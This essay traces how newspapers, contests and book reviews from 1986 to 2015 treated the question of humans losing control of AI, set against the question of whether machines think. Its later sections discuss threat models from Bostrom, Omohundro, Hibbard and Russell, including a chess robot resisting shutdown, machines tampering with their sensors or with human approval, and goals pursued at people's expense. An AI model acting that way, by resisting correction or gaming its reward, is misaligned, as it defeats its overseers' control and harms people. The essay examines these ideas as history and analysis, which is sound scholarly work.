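Between 1986 and 2016, the *New York Times* printed only about eight paragraphs a year about people losing control of AI. Stories about whether machines could think or outdo people were much bigger, especially when they covered a contest. The best-known contests were the Loebner Prize, which began in 1991, and Garry Kasparov's chess matches against IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1996 and 1997. In July 2009, the newspaper ran a front-page story about loss of control after AI researchers met in California to discuss it.

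### Thirty years of the *New York Times*

In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2017) included a category for control, which neither content analysis of the earlier coverage had. They collected the more than 3 million articles that the *New York Times* published between January 1986 and May 2016 and kept the paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", which left more than 8,000. Three paid workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, read each paragraph, rated how optimistic it was about AI, and marked which of a list of hopes and concerns it expressed.

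One concern was "loss of control", which the instructions defined as humans losing control of powerful AI systems, as in the films about Skynet or *Ex Machina*. The workers marked only 231 paragraphs for this concern in thirty years, about 3 per cent of the 8,000 that mentioned AI or robots. The newspaper published around 100,000 articles a year.

Even 231 is probably too many, because Fast and Horvitz counted a paragraph if just one of its three readers had marked it. They tested this rule on a different concern, military uses of AI, by checking the marked paragraphs themselves:

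| Votes required | Counted paragraphs that really expressed the concern | Real cases that the rule found |
|---|---|---|
| One | 81% | 100% |
| Two | 100% | 59% |
| Three | 100% | 18% |

Fast and Horvitz required only one vote because many of the concerns were rare and a stricter rule would have lost too many real cases. If the workers made mistakes about loss of control at the same rate, about 187 of the 231 paragraphs were real cases. The true error rate could be higher, since a robotic soldier is easier to recognize than a loss of control. The 100 per cent in the table is also probably too high, because Fast and Horvitz looked for real cases only among paragraphs that at least one worker had marked, so they could not find any that all three had overlooked.

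The study may also have missed some discussion of control. An article about Wiener's bottle factory might never have used the words "AI" or "robot". Workers who were thinking of Skynet might have overlooked an article about a machine that does harm by following a badly written instruction, or marked it under another heading, such as AI that lacks ethical reasoning. The figure is therefore a better measure of how often the newspaper mentioned runaway AI than of how often it discussed machine objectives.

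The share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control more than tripled between the 1980s and the last years of the study. The newspaper also published many more articles about AI from late 2009, so a large part of the 231 paragraphs probably appeared after that. Before 2009, readers would have seen fewer than eight a year. Coverage of AI in general fell after 1987, when enthusiasm for the field collapsed, and was lowest in 1995.

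Fast and Horvitz's list had eight hopes and seven concerns, ranging from better schools to cyborg soldiers, but it had no category for whether machines can think, understand or be conscious, so a paragraph about whether Deep Blue was intelligent would not have shown up in the results. The study shows that the newspaper paid little attention to loss of control, but not whether it covered the thinking question instead. The newspaper's keywords for its articles offer only a hint. "Chess" was one of the keywords most closely associated with AI in the late 1990s, though an article about chess need not discuss thinking. "Doomsday" appeared in the list for 2010 to 2015.

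For the years from 1956 to 1986, Fast and Horvitz had only short summaries of articles. Forty summaries mentioned AI, the first in 1977, and 247 mentioned robots. These robots were mostly missiles in the 1950s and spacecraft in the 1960s and 1970s. In the early 1980s, one summary reported that a robot arm had killed a factory worker. Evidently, a fatal failure to stop a machine could make news without any discussion of whether machines have minds.

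### The Loebner Prize

On 8 November 1991, Boston's Computer Museum held what the organisers billed as the first real Turing test. Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theatre equipment, had established an annual prize for the most humanlike program. Stuart Shieber, a Harvard computer scientist and one of the referees, described the event in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994) and argued that it should not have taken place.

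No program of the time could have passed Turing's test, so the prize committee made it easier. Each conversation had to keep to one topic, and the judges had to chat naturally, without "trickery or guile". Ten judges talked by terminal with six programs and two people. Each judge then ranked all eight from least to most human and drew a line between those that seemed to be programs and those that seemed to be people. Faulty equipment had delayed the start by almost two hours, and the committee cut each conversation from about fifteen minutes to seven to meet the press's deadlines.

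Five judges mistook the winning program for a person. Its author, Joseph Weintraub, had chosen "whimsical conversation" as its topic, so its nonsense seemed to fit. Three judges mistook a woman discussing Shakespeare for a computer, at least one of them because she knew so much.

Newspapers covered the Loebner Prize contest with headlines such as "Computer fools half of human panel". Shieber thought the contest had produced publicity without understanding. He argued that a prize helps technology only if it has a clear purpose and sets a task just beyond what people can already do. He imagined an annual prize for human flight in Leonardo da Vinci's time, in which the first winner has springs on his shoes, everybody else builds bigger springs, and after twenty-five years the committee complains that flight has made little progress. Loebner replied, in *Why a Loebner Prize*, that the contest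 had "introduced the Turing Test to a wide public". The contest did help to do this, as the science magazine Discover (1992) explained both the test and the prize to its readers the following March.

Weintraub's victory was also a small example of a badly chosen goal. The committee wanted programs that could hold a conversation but rewarded programs that judges could mistake for people, and Weintraub won by exploiting the difference. Wiener had feared that a machine would do much the same in a war game. In Boston a person found the loophole, and it cost the committee only $1,500, but a reporter could have used the case to explain the problem.

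Robert Epstein, who organised the contest, did mention the off switch when he wrote about it afterwards. In a passage that Shieber quotes, he asked whether, once a computer passes the Turing test, "will we have the right to turn it off?" He also asked whether it should vote and pay taxes. Turing, Good and Minsky had all discussed switching a machine off as a way for people to stay in charge, though Good and Minsky doubted that it would work. Epstein assumed that people could turn the machine off and asked whether they were entitled to. That is a fair question about a machine that might be conscious, but it concerns the machine's rights rather than human safety.

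### Kasparov against Deep Blue, 1996

In February 1996 Kasparov, the world chess champion, lost a game to Deep Blue but won the match. Deep Blue chose its moves by scoring positions, much as the early draughts programs had, but it was far faster and looked many moves ahead.

TIME's *Kasparov: Deep Blue Funk* explained why one lost game hurt so much. Cars, cranes and telescopes had outdone only human limbs and senses, but "thinking is our specialty, or so we think". Science Musings (1996), a newspaper-style science column, noted commentators' relief that brains were still superior, and beneath it an unspoken worry that human minds might be uncomfortably like Deep Blue. The unease in both passages is about what the match implied about people, not about what a machine might do to them.

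TIME followed with a cover story on 25 March 1996, Robert Wright's *Can Machines Think?* Wright pointed out that Turing had called this question too meaningless to discuss, and then turned to consciousness. Most of the article is about a dispute between the philosophers Daniel Dennett, who thought science had largely explained consciousness, and David Chalmers, who thought computers made it look more mysterious.

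Chalmers used the example of Cog, a robot under development at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Its builders planned to give it a synthetic skin that would send signals to its computer, and the computer could then make the robot pull back from a damaging object. A person who touches something hot also pulls back, but feels pain too. Since signals alone can explain the robot's movement, Chalmers asked why people feel pain at all.

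Wright mentioned that computers were taking over more jobs, but did not discuss what goals they should have or whether people could stop them. He used Chalmers's argument to discuss God and the soul, but it also has a consequence for control. If signals can explain everything a machine does, then a lack of feelings will not prevent it from doing anything, including harm. That weakens the no-will argument, at least for anyone who thinks of a will as something felt.

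His article shows that a leading magazine could devote a cover story to machine minds without mentioning control, whereas TIME's 1950 cover story had at least raised the question of whether machines might come to rule. But it does not show that the debate about minds displaced the question of control, since nobody in the article raises that question and is told that machines have no minds.

### The rematch of 1997

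Deep Blue won the rematch against Kasparov on 11 May 1997. IBM had a press room for 90 people, but according to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, an account of the match, more than 300 journalists received accreditation. *Newsweek* put Kasparov on its cover with the words "The Brain's Last Stand". *Man v machine* (Lockwood, 1997), published in the *Independent*, considered whether humans were still the only ones with true intelligence.

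A week after the match, Saletan (1997) listed twenty kinds of reaction to it in the online magazine *Slate*. Sorted by subject, they look like this:

| Subject | Kinds of reaction | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Whether Deep Blue was intelligent | 9 | It cannot be, because it has no emotions |
| Whether the match was a fair measure | 4 | Kasparov lost his composure |
| What IBM and Kasparov were after | 4 | IBM wanted the publicity |
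| Machines conquering people | 1 | "The Brain's Last Stand" |
| Jobs | 1 | A computer can take your job without being creative |
| Who was in charge of the computer | 1 | "In the End, Still a Pawn" |

Saletan listed arguments rather than counting articles, so the table does not show shares of coverage. He thought the conquest story was the most common reaction, and complained that many reporters never thought to ask whether computers can think. If he was right, the thinking question did not dominate the news even in the week when it was most likely to. Much of the press covered the event as a contest, and the arguments about intelligence came largely from columnists.

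The *Los Angeles Times* headline "In the End, Still a Pawn" came closest to raising the question of control. The point was that people had not really lost to Deep Blue, because they had built and programmed it. Samuel had made a similar point about computers in 1960, and it was true of Deep Blue, whose builders had chosen its objective and could switch it off at any time.

Another argument on Saletan's list was that Deep Blue was not intelligent because it could not see beyond its task. Richard Cohen of the *Washington Post* admired Kasparov's decision to resign the last game and storm out, and thought it showed a human advantage, since a computer could never decide that a game was no longer worth playing. Eleven years later, Omohundro also described a machine whose only goal was chess, but he was concerned with how it would behave rather than how clever it was. He used a chess-playing robot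 to explain why a more capable machine with such a narrow goal would be dangerous.

Kasparov raised the problem of inspecting a machine's decisions. *Big Blue's Hand of God*, *Newsweek*'s report on the match, asked how to respond to "a computer that refuses to act like a computer". The computer had played the second game so subtly that Kasparov suspected human help. A printout later showed that it had made one surprising pawn move simply because it had looked further ahead. Kasparov wanted printouts for a future match to study the computer's habits. People need this kind of access to keep control of a machine, but here it mattered only for deciding whether IBM had cheated and who might win next time.

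The columnist Charles Krauthammer drew a warning about control from Deep Blue's chess match. In *Be Afraid* (1997), an essay on the Washington Examiner's website, he wrote that the computer would "grow ever beyond our control, even our understanding". He reached this warning by considering whether machines can think. Deep Blue had played the second game so much like a person that he thought it had passed a Turing test for chess. He argued that consciousness and free will had emerged in people as their brains became more complex, so they might emerge in complex machines too. The result would be creatures with wills and better logic than people, but no human feelings.

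Krauthammer's best evidence was a remark by Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's creators, who said of a particular move that "you can never know for sure exactly why it did what it did". Krauthammer compared the move to Adam's decision to eat the apple. But Campbell's team knew the machine's objective and could turn it off, so they had control of it even though they couldn't fully explain the move. Krauthammer also made the danger seem remote by tying it to self-awareness and free will, which he thought might take centuries to develop, so readers who believed him had little reason to worry about the machines of the next few decades.

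### Why contests make better news

IBM helped shape the story of the chess match. Bory (2019), in *Deep new*, studied newspapers, magazines, broadcasts and documentaries about the match and found that IBM and the broadcasters presented it as a struggle between humankind and an obscure, humanlike player. Saletan, however, wrote that IBM had always presented the computer as a human achievement because it did not want to look like the villain. IBM had reason to do both, since a struggle drew an audience and a reassuring message suited its customers. It spent around $5 million on the computer and the match, and marketing analysts valued the publicity at about $150 million, a return no company could expect from an event about badly chosen objectives.

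A contest also suits newspapers because editors know the date in advance, there are two sides, and there is a result before the deadline. The control question has no scheduled result to report. People often discover that a machine has the wrong objective only after they have put it to use, so the story may not appear until there has been an accident, as with the robot arm.

Chess leaves out the hardest part of the control question, which is whether a machine has the right goal. The rules define checkmate and everybody accepts them, so nobody watching Deep Blue had to ask. Wiener had pointed out in 1960 that war differs from draughts in this respect. Spectators will rarely learn much about badly chosen goals from a good public contest, because they need to agree on what counts as winning. They could have learned about them from the Loebner Prize, but only because its rules were poor.

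These reasons for preferring contests could have kept AI control out of the news even if nobody had cared whether machines think. They don't depend on a belief that mindless machines are safe.

### The Asilomar panel and the front page

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who later co-wrote the *New York Times* study, was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). He set up a panel on the long-term future of AI, with Bart Selman of Cornell University as co-chair. According to AAAI, the panel's task included responding to concerns about "loss of human control of computer-based intelligences". AAAI's description of the panel cited Good and Vinge, so their arguments had reached the field's leaders by then.

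Nineteen of the AAAI panel's 25 members met in February 2009 at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where biologists had discussed the risks of genetic engineering in 1975. In their interim report that August, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) wrote that the members were generally sceptical about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control. The group that studied these fears suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were. The panel also wanted more research on how to verify what complex systems might do. Another group wanted machines that could explain their reasoning and goals, and smoother ways of handing decisions back to people.

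The panel was sceptical because the danger seemed distant or exaggerated, not because machines lacked minds. People could share that view whatever they thought about consciousness. Horvitz and Selman wrote that AI had progressed gradually and that researchers openly called the pace somewhat disappointing. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a later set of slides, Selman recalled that the warnings had come from outside the field and that the panel had found them too alarmist.

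The panel also believed that the public thought too much about loss of control. Horvitz and Selman complained that ordinary people, novelists and futurists dwelt on catastrophe or utopia and overlooked nearer problems. They cited no survey, and much of what they had in mind was fiction. But their complaint is a reason not to treat 231 newspaper paragraphs as a measure of everything the public heard, since someone who never read about runaway machines in the *New York Times* could still have seen them in films.

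Panel members presented their work at a conference in Pasadena on 15 July, according to the programme entry for IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009). Ten days later, the New York Times published *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009). Although the headline is about intelligence, the article's first full sentence reports that scientists were debating whether to limit research that might lead to "loss of human control" over systems doing a growing share of society's work, from fighting wars to answering customers' calls.

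Many of the article's examples do not require a machine that thinks. They include computer viruses that nobody can stop, robots that can kill without human direction, and criminals using synthetic speech to impersonate people. The reporter wrote that the researchers generally discounted superintelligence and thought HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, was a long way off. One of them, Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University, said the meeting had made him want to speak out more, particularly about how much personal data others were collecting. The article also named Good, Vinge and Bill Joy, whose older arguments readers could then look up.

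The panel mostly wanted to calm people, but it had helped to put loss of control on the front page. Fast and Horvitz later quoted the article as an example of the concern they were counting, and noted that coverage of AI began to rise soon afterwards. They did not claim that the article caused the rise, which also followed new successes with neural networks. Horvitz was not a detached observer, since he had convened the panel, spoken to the reporter and helped to design the count.

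The article also drew a reply that recalls Armstrong's review of Turing's broadcast. In *The Singularity*, a post on the blog Computational Complexity dated 31 July 2009, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote that the report read a bit like bad science fiction. He believed that people have a self-awareness and a kind of reasoning that machines can never have, and concluded that the singularity would never happen. Most of the 25 comments were about whether the brain is a kind of computer. One reader mentioned that computers can be turned off, but only in a list of ways they differ from brains.

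Fortnow's reply made some sense as an answer to David McAllester, a panel member who had told him that computers would eventually outthink people. A machine that could never reason as well as a person would be less likely to outsmart one. But the reply did not address the viruses and weapons in the newspaper's report, which could do damage without reasoning like a person.

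## Book reviews

Many people learn about a book only from its reviews. In October 2014 *The New York Review of Books* published John Searle's review of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Searle argued that computers would not set out to destroy people, because computers have no desires. Bostrom had written that his argument did not depend on whether a machine had real intentions. Few critics have responded so directly to a book about control with an argument about minds. Several other reviewers of AI books discussed how people could understand, correct or limit a machine.

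This section compares seven reviews, written between 1962 and 2015, of three books: Mortimer Taube's *Computers and Common Sense*, Joseph Weizenbaum's *Computer Power and Human Reason* and *Superintelligence*. All seven are available online, either whole or through replies that quote or summarize them. They were chosen for convenience and are not a representative sample. Archives preserve quarrels between well-known academics better than short notices in local newspapers, and none of the seven dates from between 1976 and 2014. Reviewers in those years may have written quite differently. The books they had to discuss included Moravec's *Mind Children* and *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), in which the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose argued that human understanding goes beyond anything a computer can do.

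We ask three questions about each review: What did the book's author write about control? Did the reviewer mention it? Did the reviewer's verdict depend on whether machines can think?

### Taube and the librarians

Taube, an expert on library indexing, subtitled his 1961 book *The Myth of Thinking Machines*. Jahoda reviewed it in *Machine Translation* (*College & Research Libraries*, 1962), listing its subjects as machine translation, learning machines, relations between people and machines, the meaning of meaning, and the need for criticism in science.

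Jahoda explained two of Taube's arguments. Taube held that a machine could translate only if someone could break both languages into formal elements and match them one to one, and he thought neither step was possible. He also argued that although a programmer can state the rules of chess formally, no machine could learn to play, because by his estimate a forty-move game would require 10¹²⁰ instructions. That number is irrelevant to a machine that examines only some of the possible moves, as Samuel's draughts program did.

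Jahoda wrote that, on an unsophisticated level, Taube's book reassured librarians that computers would not take their jobs. He doubted that Taube was detached enough to be a good critic, but expected the book to stimulate thought. He did not mention what goals machines might have or whether people could stop them. This is weak evidence that the debate drew attention away from those questions, because Taube had set out to show what machines could not do and Jahoda reported that fairly.

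Crossman's review, *The Kiss and the Promise*, similarly presented Dreyfus's book *What Computers Can't Do* to psychologists as a series of arguments that a computer cannot behave much like an intelligent person. Reviews of books about machine thinking will naturally be about machine thinking, so a fairer test would use a book whose author also wrote about control.

### Weizenbaum's *Computer Power and Human Reason*

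In the 1960s, Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist in conversation. It disturbed him that people treated the program as a sympathetic companion, and in 1976 he published a book about what computers ought not to do. The German translation, published in 1978, had reached its fifteenth printing by 2020, according to the publication details in Sarasin (2022).

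Weizenbaum did not deny that AI was possible. According to *What computers shouldn’t do*, a set of University of St Andrews teaching notes, he thought that people should not hand computers decisions in law, psychotherapy or battlefield planning, especially because large AI programs are incomprehensible. The notes give Deep Blue's unexplained moves as a later example. In 1985 remarks quoted in *Judging Computation*, Weizenbaum said people should fear that computers would increasingly be given "inherently human problems" to solve.

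Weizenbaum's argument covers a good part of the control question, because people who don't understand a program's decisions are badly placed to correct them. But he worried mostly about people giving up their judgement, and less about a machine that pursues a badly stated objective.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, wrote a hostile review of Weizenbaum's book. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) went through the five "main points" that McCarthy had found in it. These were that computers cannot be made to reason as powerfully as humans, that there are tasks computers should not do, that science has given people a wrong view of life, that science is not the main source of knowledge, and that certain people and institutions are bad.

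Weizenbaum had written that he saw "no way to put a bound on the degree of intelligence" a computer might attain. He argued that a computer learns from a different experience of the world, so its intelligence will always be alien to ours in some human affairs. A machine could therefore be extremely capable and still be the wrong judge in a divorce case. By his account, McCarthy had mistaken a claim about which decisions people should keep for a claim about what computers can do, the kind of substitution the displacement claim predicts.

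But McCarthy had also reported the moral claim, and Weizenbaum agreed that it was "genuinely a main point". None of the five points concerned people's inability to understand large programs. Weizenbaum complained about much of the review, including McCarthy's suggestions that the book came out of "new left" politics and a struggle over jobs at his university, but he did not complain about that omission. He said the book's main point was that no single way of seeing the world is sufficient, so author and critic both passed over the part about control. Politics and the status of science distracted them from it at least as much as the question of machine minds did.

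Their disagreement over psychotherapy was typical. McCarthy did not object to treatment by machine if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that lobotomy also "cures" some disorders, and that a patient who confides in a machine will come to see himself as an object. This objection may be right, and it would apply equally to a machine that people understood perfectly and could switch off at any time.

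### Two reviewers who asked how to trust a program

Joshua Lederberg and Bruce Buchanan of Stanford University focused more on control. Both had worked on a program that helped chemists identify molecules, which gave them a reason to defend the field but also some experience of relying on a program's answers.

Lederberg (1976), a geneticist, spent much of his review on what machines could do. He agreed that the prophets of the 1950s had been wrong, but he thought Weizenbaum's own prophecy, that machines would never match human creative imagination, was mostly a statement of faith. He called the argument over whether the brain is ultimately knowable "a sterile debate". He wanted people to develop programs that grow beyond what their programmers wrote, because he could not see how anyone would solve the more complex problems by writing every step in detail. But he warned that people should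 not trust such a program merely because they believed they had designed it intelligently, since it would be an experiment "to be validated only by experience".

Lederberg in effect accepted Turing's point that the teacher of a learning machine may not know what is going on inside it, and added a rule for dealing with that. The rule is good for a chemistry program, because a chemist can check the program's answers in the laboratory. It helps much less with Wiener's war-game machine, because validating that machine by experience would take a nuclear war.

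Few newspaper readers could have seen this passage. Lederberg noted on a copy of the *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* that the *New York Times Book Review* had requested and accepted the piece, but as far as he knew it had not appeared in print.

In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum’s Computer Power and Human Reason*, written for the magazine *Pharos*, Buchanan (1976) reduced the book to a short argument. In this summary, Weizenbaum argues that it is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons, and that computers can never fully understand human problems because they must ignore any part of human experience that people cannot put into language. Weizenbaum concludes that it is wrong to have computers deal with human affairs.

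Buchanan saw that even if the second premise were true and computers could never duplicate all of human intelligence, people might still be right to use them in place of humans for some tasks, depending on what counts as dehumanizing. He pointed out that voting deliberately treats people as anonymous. He could therefore judge the book without deciding whether machines could think, and he went on to ask when a program is dangerous.

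He answered that a program is more dangerous in the hands of a poor manager than a competent one. A competent manager understands the basis for the program's decisions and keeps the "ability and willingness to override" it. Programmers can help by writing programs that show their reasoning and answer questions about their assumptions. More than thirty years later, a group on the AAAI panel at Asilomar asked for much the same thing.

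Buchanan's criterion assumes that the manager has time to follow the reasoning and knows enough to find the mistake. Wiener had doubted the first assumption in 1960. Buchanan recommended Wiener's *God and Golem, Inc.* as a less inflammatory treatment of the same concerns, but the passage he quoted was about giving people and computers the tasks that suit each. He did not mention the book's discussion of machines that follow instructions literally, so a reader of *Pharos* would have taken Wiener for a moderate with sensible views on the division of labour.

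When Stanford was preparing a memo that would contain all three reviews, Lederberg (1976) suggested a line saying that people had already discussed them widely "via the networks". Those networks then mainly linked universities and research laboratories, so most of the people following the argument worked with computers.

An economist or an engineer elsewhere might have learned of Weizenbaum's book through another review, RAND's *A Computer and Its Man*. Its summary accurately describes his purpose as showing that computers ought not to engage in certain activities and that people ought not to do certain kinds of research. The summary does not mention whether computers think.

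### Searle's review of *Superintelligence*

Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that people may one day build a machine far more capable than themselves, and that it could quickly improve its own abilities and might then pursue its final goal in ways that leave no room for humans. Much of the book is about what such goals might be and how people could influence them.

In 2014, the *New York Review* gave the book to Searle, a philosopher who often wrote for it about consciousness. Its list of his articles includes reviews of two books on the subject by Christof Koch and one by Antonio Damasio. In 1999, he had reviewed Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* under the title *I Married a Computer*. The list doesn't show why the editors chose him, but it is not surprising that he wrote about whether computers have minds. An engineer would probably have written a different review.

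As an essay on his article in The Hedgehog Review (2014) explains, Searle began by distinguishing things that exist whatever anyone thinks about them, such as mountains and molecules, from things that exist only because people have certain attitudes, such as money and marriage. He put a machine's computation in the second group, because what happens inside a computer counts as adding or playing chess only because conscious people interpret it that way. This claim goes further than his Chinese Room argument, which was about understanding.

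Searle applied this to Deep Blue, arguing that it did not literally play chess because it was conscious of nothing. In his view, Kasparov had to be conscious that he was playing and that a knight was threatening his queen in order to play chess and win.

He then considered the objection that only a machine's behaviour matters. He accepted this for many purposes, such as flying aeroplanes or driving cars, where he thought it didn't matter whether the computer was conscious. But he thought the danger Bostrom described was different, because people who worry about "a maliciously motivated superintelligence destroying us" are worrying about real malice. He argued that real motivation requires consciousness, which computers lack. He concluded that they have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency", and that there is no real danger of their rising up to kill people "all by themselves".

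Samuel had written in *Science* in 1960 that a machine has no will. Searle offered the same reassurance, with a much more developed theory of why machines lack one. The theory may be correct, though philosophers still argue about it. But Searle was addressing the fear that a machine would act "maliciously", and Bostrom's argument did not depend on malice, as his paperclip example had already shown in 2003.

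Searle gave the best reason to doubt that a machine must be conscious to be dangerous. He wrote that it is easy to imagine robots "programmed by a conscious mind to kill every recognizable human in sight". Such robots would have no more desires than Deep Blue, but they would still kill people. In this example, people could be safe only if nobody wrote the program. Searle contrasted these robots with computers that decide to destroy us out of their own beliefs and desires. He left out the case that most concerned Bostrom, in which people program a machine to do something that sounds harmless, and it kills them because that is an effective way to do it.

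MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* points out that Searle did not mention two passages in which Bostrom had anticipated his argument. In one, Bostrom wrote that his definition of superintelligence was "noncommittal regarding qualia", meaning the felt qualities of experience. In the other, a footnote, he disagreed with Searle and said he believed a machine could have true intentionality, but that this seemed irrelevant to the concerns of the book. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the later name of Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, so it was defending its own subject as well as Bostrom's book.) Searle also wrote that Bostrom was warning of an "impending apocalypse" and that intelligent computers would come "soon", but Bostrom had been more doubtful about an early date than the AI experts whose forecasts he cited.

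Searle's reassurance applied only to computers. He thought that people might someday build an artificial brain that really produces consciousness, just as an artificial heart, unlike a computer model of one, really pumps blood. By his own argument, such a machine could have malice.

### Harm without malice

Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, disagreed with Searle within weeks, arguing that the danger of AI is in its behaviour and that whether it is conscious is irrelevant. A self-driving car can kill people, which is why Google had made great efforts to design safety into its cars. Hibbard thought that computers able to run the whole world economy and act as companions to every human would be far more dangerous.

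Hibbard named two faults, both forms of what researchers call wireheading. A machine might deceive itself about what it observes, like a thermostat that warms its own sensor instead of the room. Or it might tamper with the source of approval for its actions, for example by changing people so that they approve of whatever it does. Hibbard also expected people to use superintelligent machines to compete with one another, and to grow careless about the dangers as they did so. None of these problems requires malice. His comment is barely a page long and does not try to show how likely any of them are.

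MIRI's longer reply described how harm could arise step by step. Programmers have good commercial reasons to build machines that plan better and predict the results of their actions more accurately. They also have reasons to let these machines help design better ones. The machines become harder to inspect as they improve. If one simply carries out whatever plan scores highest, it may treat people as resources or competition.

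MIRI quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell to explain why a high score could be bad for people. He described a system that optimizes a function of several variables when the objective depends on only some of them. Such a system will often set the other variables to extreme values, and one of those variables may be something people care about.

Suppose a program chooses a delivery van's speed and is scored only on how long the trip takes. A 10-kilometre trip takes ten minutes at 60 kilometres an hour and five minutes at 120, so the program will choose 120 over 60, and the van's top speed over either. Driving faster also puts pedestrians in more danger, but the score leaves that out, so the program will allow any amount of danger to save a few more seconds. The danger becomes extreme because it is linked to speed. The program would have no reason to repaint the van, since the colour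 doesn't affect the trip time.

MIRI also cited a real case from 2012, when faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital made millions of automatic trades in forty-five minutes and cost the firm $440 million. This is good evidence that a program can do great harm quickly without any motive, and Wiener could have used it to illustrate his point about speed. But the firm did stop the trading, and the program did nothing to prevent it. Like Wiener's bottle factory, the case shows an expensive mistake but doesn't show how a machine could become impossible for people to stop. To explain that, MIRI relied on Russell, who made the same argument as Omohundro about self-preservation and resources.

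MIRI answered Searle's point about Deep Blue by imagining a person trapped on a giant chessboard, where a robotic knight controlled by Deep Blue could crush him. Knowing which outcomes the machine tends to bring about, and how good it is at doing so, would be more urgent for him than knowing whether it is literally playing chess. MIRI also noted that people can predict what a bear will do without knowing whether bears are conscious. Finding out might change how people ought to treat bears, but it probably wouldn't change the safety advice for hikers.

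David Chalmers had addressed objections like Searle's before the review appeared. A participant in *Searle vs Bostrom* (Forumite, 2022) quotes a passage in which Chalmers proposed, for the purposes of the argument, to measure intelligence by behaviour alone. He wrote that systems that produce apparently superintelligent results would transform the world "whether or not these systems are truly conscious or intelligent".

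Searle reviewed *Superintelligence* together with *The 4th Revolution* by the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who protested in a letter to The New York Review of Books. Floridi agreed with Searle that digital systems cannot think or know, but wrote that the pressing problem was "what our environments are gradually enabling them to achieve". He argued that machines no cleverer than a toaster were replacing people at more and more tasks because people had rearranged the world to suit them. In his published answer, Searle discussed whether information depends on consciousness and whether Turing had held Floridi's views, but did not address what unthinking machines might do.

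### What Searle could answer

Searle could accept all these examples and say that they describe dangerous tools. In *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, Levine takes him to mean that computers are dangerous only when people misuse them, as they can misuse fire or nuclear reactions. On this reading, Knight Capital's loss was a human mistake, and so is any disaster that follows from a badly written objective. This is close to Samuel's best defence, but it no longer reassures us that computers are safe. A nuclear reactor is dangerous even though it has no desires, and the people who run reactors spend a great deal on preventing accidents that nobody intends.

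Searle might do better to argue that a machine without consciousness could never become capable enough to be a threat. He wrote that a thing with no connection to consciousness cannot do "much of anything else cognitive". If he meant that such a machine's behaviour would always fall short of a person's, the danger Bostrom described would not arise. MIRI admitted that it could not rule this out, since nobody understands what consciousness does for human thought. But Searle had already granted that unconscious computers could fly aeroplanes and win at chess, and he named no ability that they could never gain. Computers have gained many more abilities since 2014 without anyone first settling whether they are conscious.

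Searle could also answer with his distinction between mountains and money. If a machine's goal exists only in how people describe it, perhaps nothing in the machine would keep it pursuing that goal in a new situation. The chess robot resists being switched off because it still aims to win when circumstances change. Searle could say that a description can't keep the robot aiming to win, and that the robot would do whatever its circuits made it do, which might be very little.

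This objection doesn't apply to a machine that compares the likely results of its actions and takes the action with the highest score. It would be a serious objection to anyone who assumed that every program with a score to maximize must behave like a determined person. The machine will behave the same way even if people describe it without the word "goal", as MIRI offered to do. Whether engineers will build machines that work this way consistently, across many kinds of situation, is an open question, which they can investigate by examining and testing the machines, without a theory of consciousness.

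### Reviews that discussed goals

Other reviewers of *Superintelligence* disagreed with Bostrom but kept to his subject. Dan Gordon wrote in *Machine Smart*, in Issues in Science and Technology, that most of the book was about what an all-powerful machine's final goals might be and how people could influence them. He mocked Bostrom's proposals as a job for life for philosophers, but called the case "a serious argument".

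Gordon mainly objected that nobody knew how to get from the software of 2015 to general intelligence. It might emerge from larger systems, from something like human drives, or from copying the organization of the brain. He discussed whether software could have purposes of "its own", which is partly a question about minds, but he used the question to make the control problem look harder. If people do not know where a machine's intelligence comes from, he asked, how can they hope to limit its motives? He thought a machine might discard human moral rules as easily as adults give up Santa Claus. His only hopeful idea was to give young machines something like the conscience that Freud thought children acquire, which would work imperfectly but perhaps well enough.

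Goertzel (2015) reviewed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as someone trying to build generally intelligent machines, and he opposed leaving that work to a small, officially approved group. He agreed with Bostrom that such machines were possible and could soon far surpass people, but he objected that Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought of every intelligent system as maximizing a reward. He accepted that a powerful reward maximizer with a foolish goal might well cover the universe with paperclips. But he preferred to think of intelligence as something that develops and reorganizes itself along with its surroundings, and he believed the danger looked smaller that way. He also complained that Bostrom had shown only that terrible outcomes were possible, while people discussed them as if they were likely.

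Goertzel's complaint about likelihood is reasonable, but his alternative is less comforting than he suggests, since a machine whose aims keep changing unpredictably might be even harder to correct than one with a fixed aim. The two men were arguing about what a machine would pursue, so Goertzel could make his case without deciding whether the machine would be conscious.

### How the reviews compare

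| Book | Reviewer | What the author wrote about control | Did the reviewer discuss it? | Did the verdict depend on whether machines can think? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taube | Jahoda | Little in Jahoda's account, though he lists relations between people and machines | No | Partly |
| Weizenbaum | McCarthy | People should keep some decisions, partly because nobody understands large programs | Only as tasks that computers should not do | Partly |
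| Weizenbaum | Lederberg | As above | Yes, on when to trust a program | Partly |
| Weizenbaum | Buchanan | As above | Yes, on understanding and overriding programs | No |
| Bostrom | Searle | A machine may pursue a harmful goal and resist correction | Only as a revolt by malicious machines | Yes |
| Bostrom | Gordon | As above | Yes, on limiting a machine's motives | Partly |
| Bostrom | Goertzel | As above | Yes, on whether machines must maximize a reward | No |

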